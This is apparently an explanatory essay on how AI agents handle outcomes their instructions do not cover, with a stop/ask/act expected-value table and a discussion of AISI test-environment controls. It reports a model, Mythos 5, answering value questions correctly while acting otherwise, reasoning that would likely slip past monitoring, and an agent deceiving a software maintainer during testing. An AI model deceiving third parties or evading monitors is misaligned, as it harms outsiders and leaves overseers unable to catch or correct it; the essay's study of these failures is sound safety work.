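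OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. This is a reasonable response to the problem of unlisted outcomes. A designer who includes honesty among the values doesn't have to foresee bereavement fares or fake accounts. Faithfulness to intent could also lead a travel assistant to suggest the video call, since the traveller presumably wants a successful meeting.

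Broad values are much harder to check than a list. A program can verify that a fare rose by no more than 200, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an agent showed enough care. The values can also conflict, as when doing what a user clearly intends would harm somebody else. A reviewer then has to judge how well the model weighed the two.

Asking Mythos 5 about its values is a poor check, because it usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked about the attack. Reading its reasoning is better but can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem justified. To find out whether a model acts on a value, a reviewer has to look at what it does under pressure, preferably when it doesn't suspect a test.

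### Stopping, asking or judging

An agent that encounters an unlisted outcome can stop, ask or use its own judgement, and the best choice depends on the stakes. Suppose a new plan has a 90% chance of improving on the routine option by 0.2 and a 10% chance of causing a loss. If the agent stops, it falls back on the routine option, for a gain of 0. If it asks, the person can tell whether the plan is good, but the time and attention this takes reduce the gain by 0.05.

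| Possible loss | Stop | Ask | Judge and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13 | 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12 |

The agent should use its judgement when the possible loss is small and ask when the loss is large. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should act when the possible loss is 1 and stop when it is 3.

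The calculation takes the 10% and the size of the loss as given, but an agent has to estimate both. An agent that prioritizes finishing its task may underestimate them and so not ask when asking is most needed. Asking is also enough only if the person who answers is the one who would bear the loss. A traveller can decide whether to accept a long layover, but can't consent on the airline's behalf to a lie. Likewise, the testers at the institute had no right to let an agent deceive a software maintainer.

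Outsiders are therefore safer if stopping doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and finer controls on internet access. Such controls are practical for a test, where the agent needs the internet mainly to download tools. A travel assistant has to deal with airlines and hotels to do its job, so its designers can't protect outsiders just by cutting it off from them.
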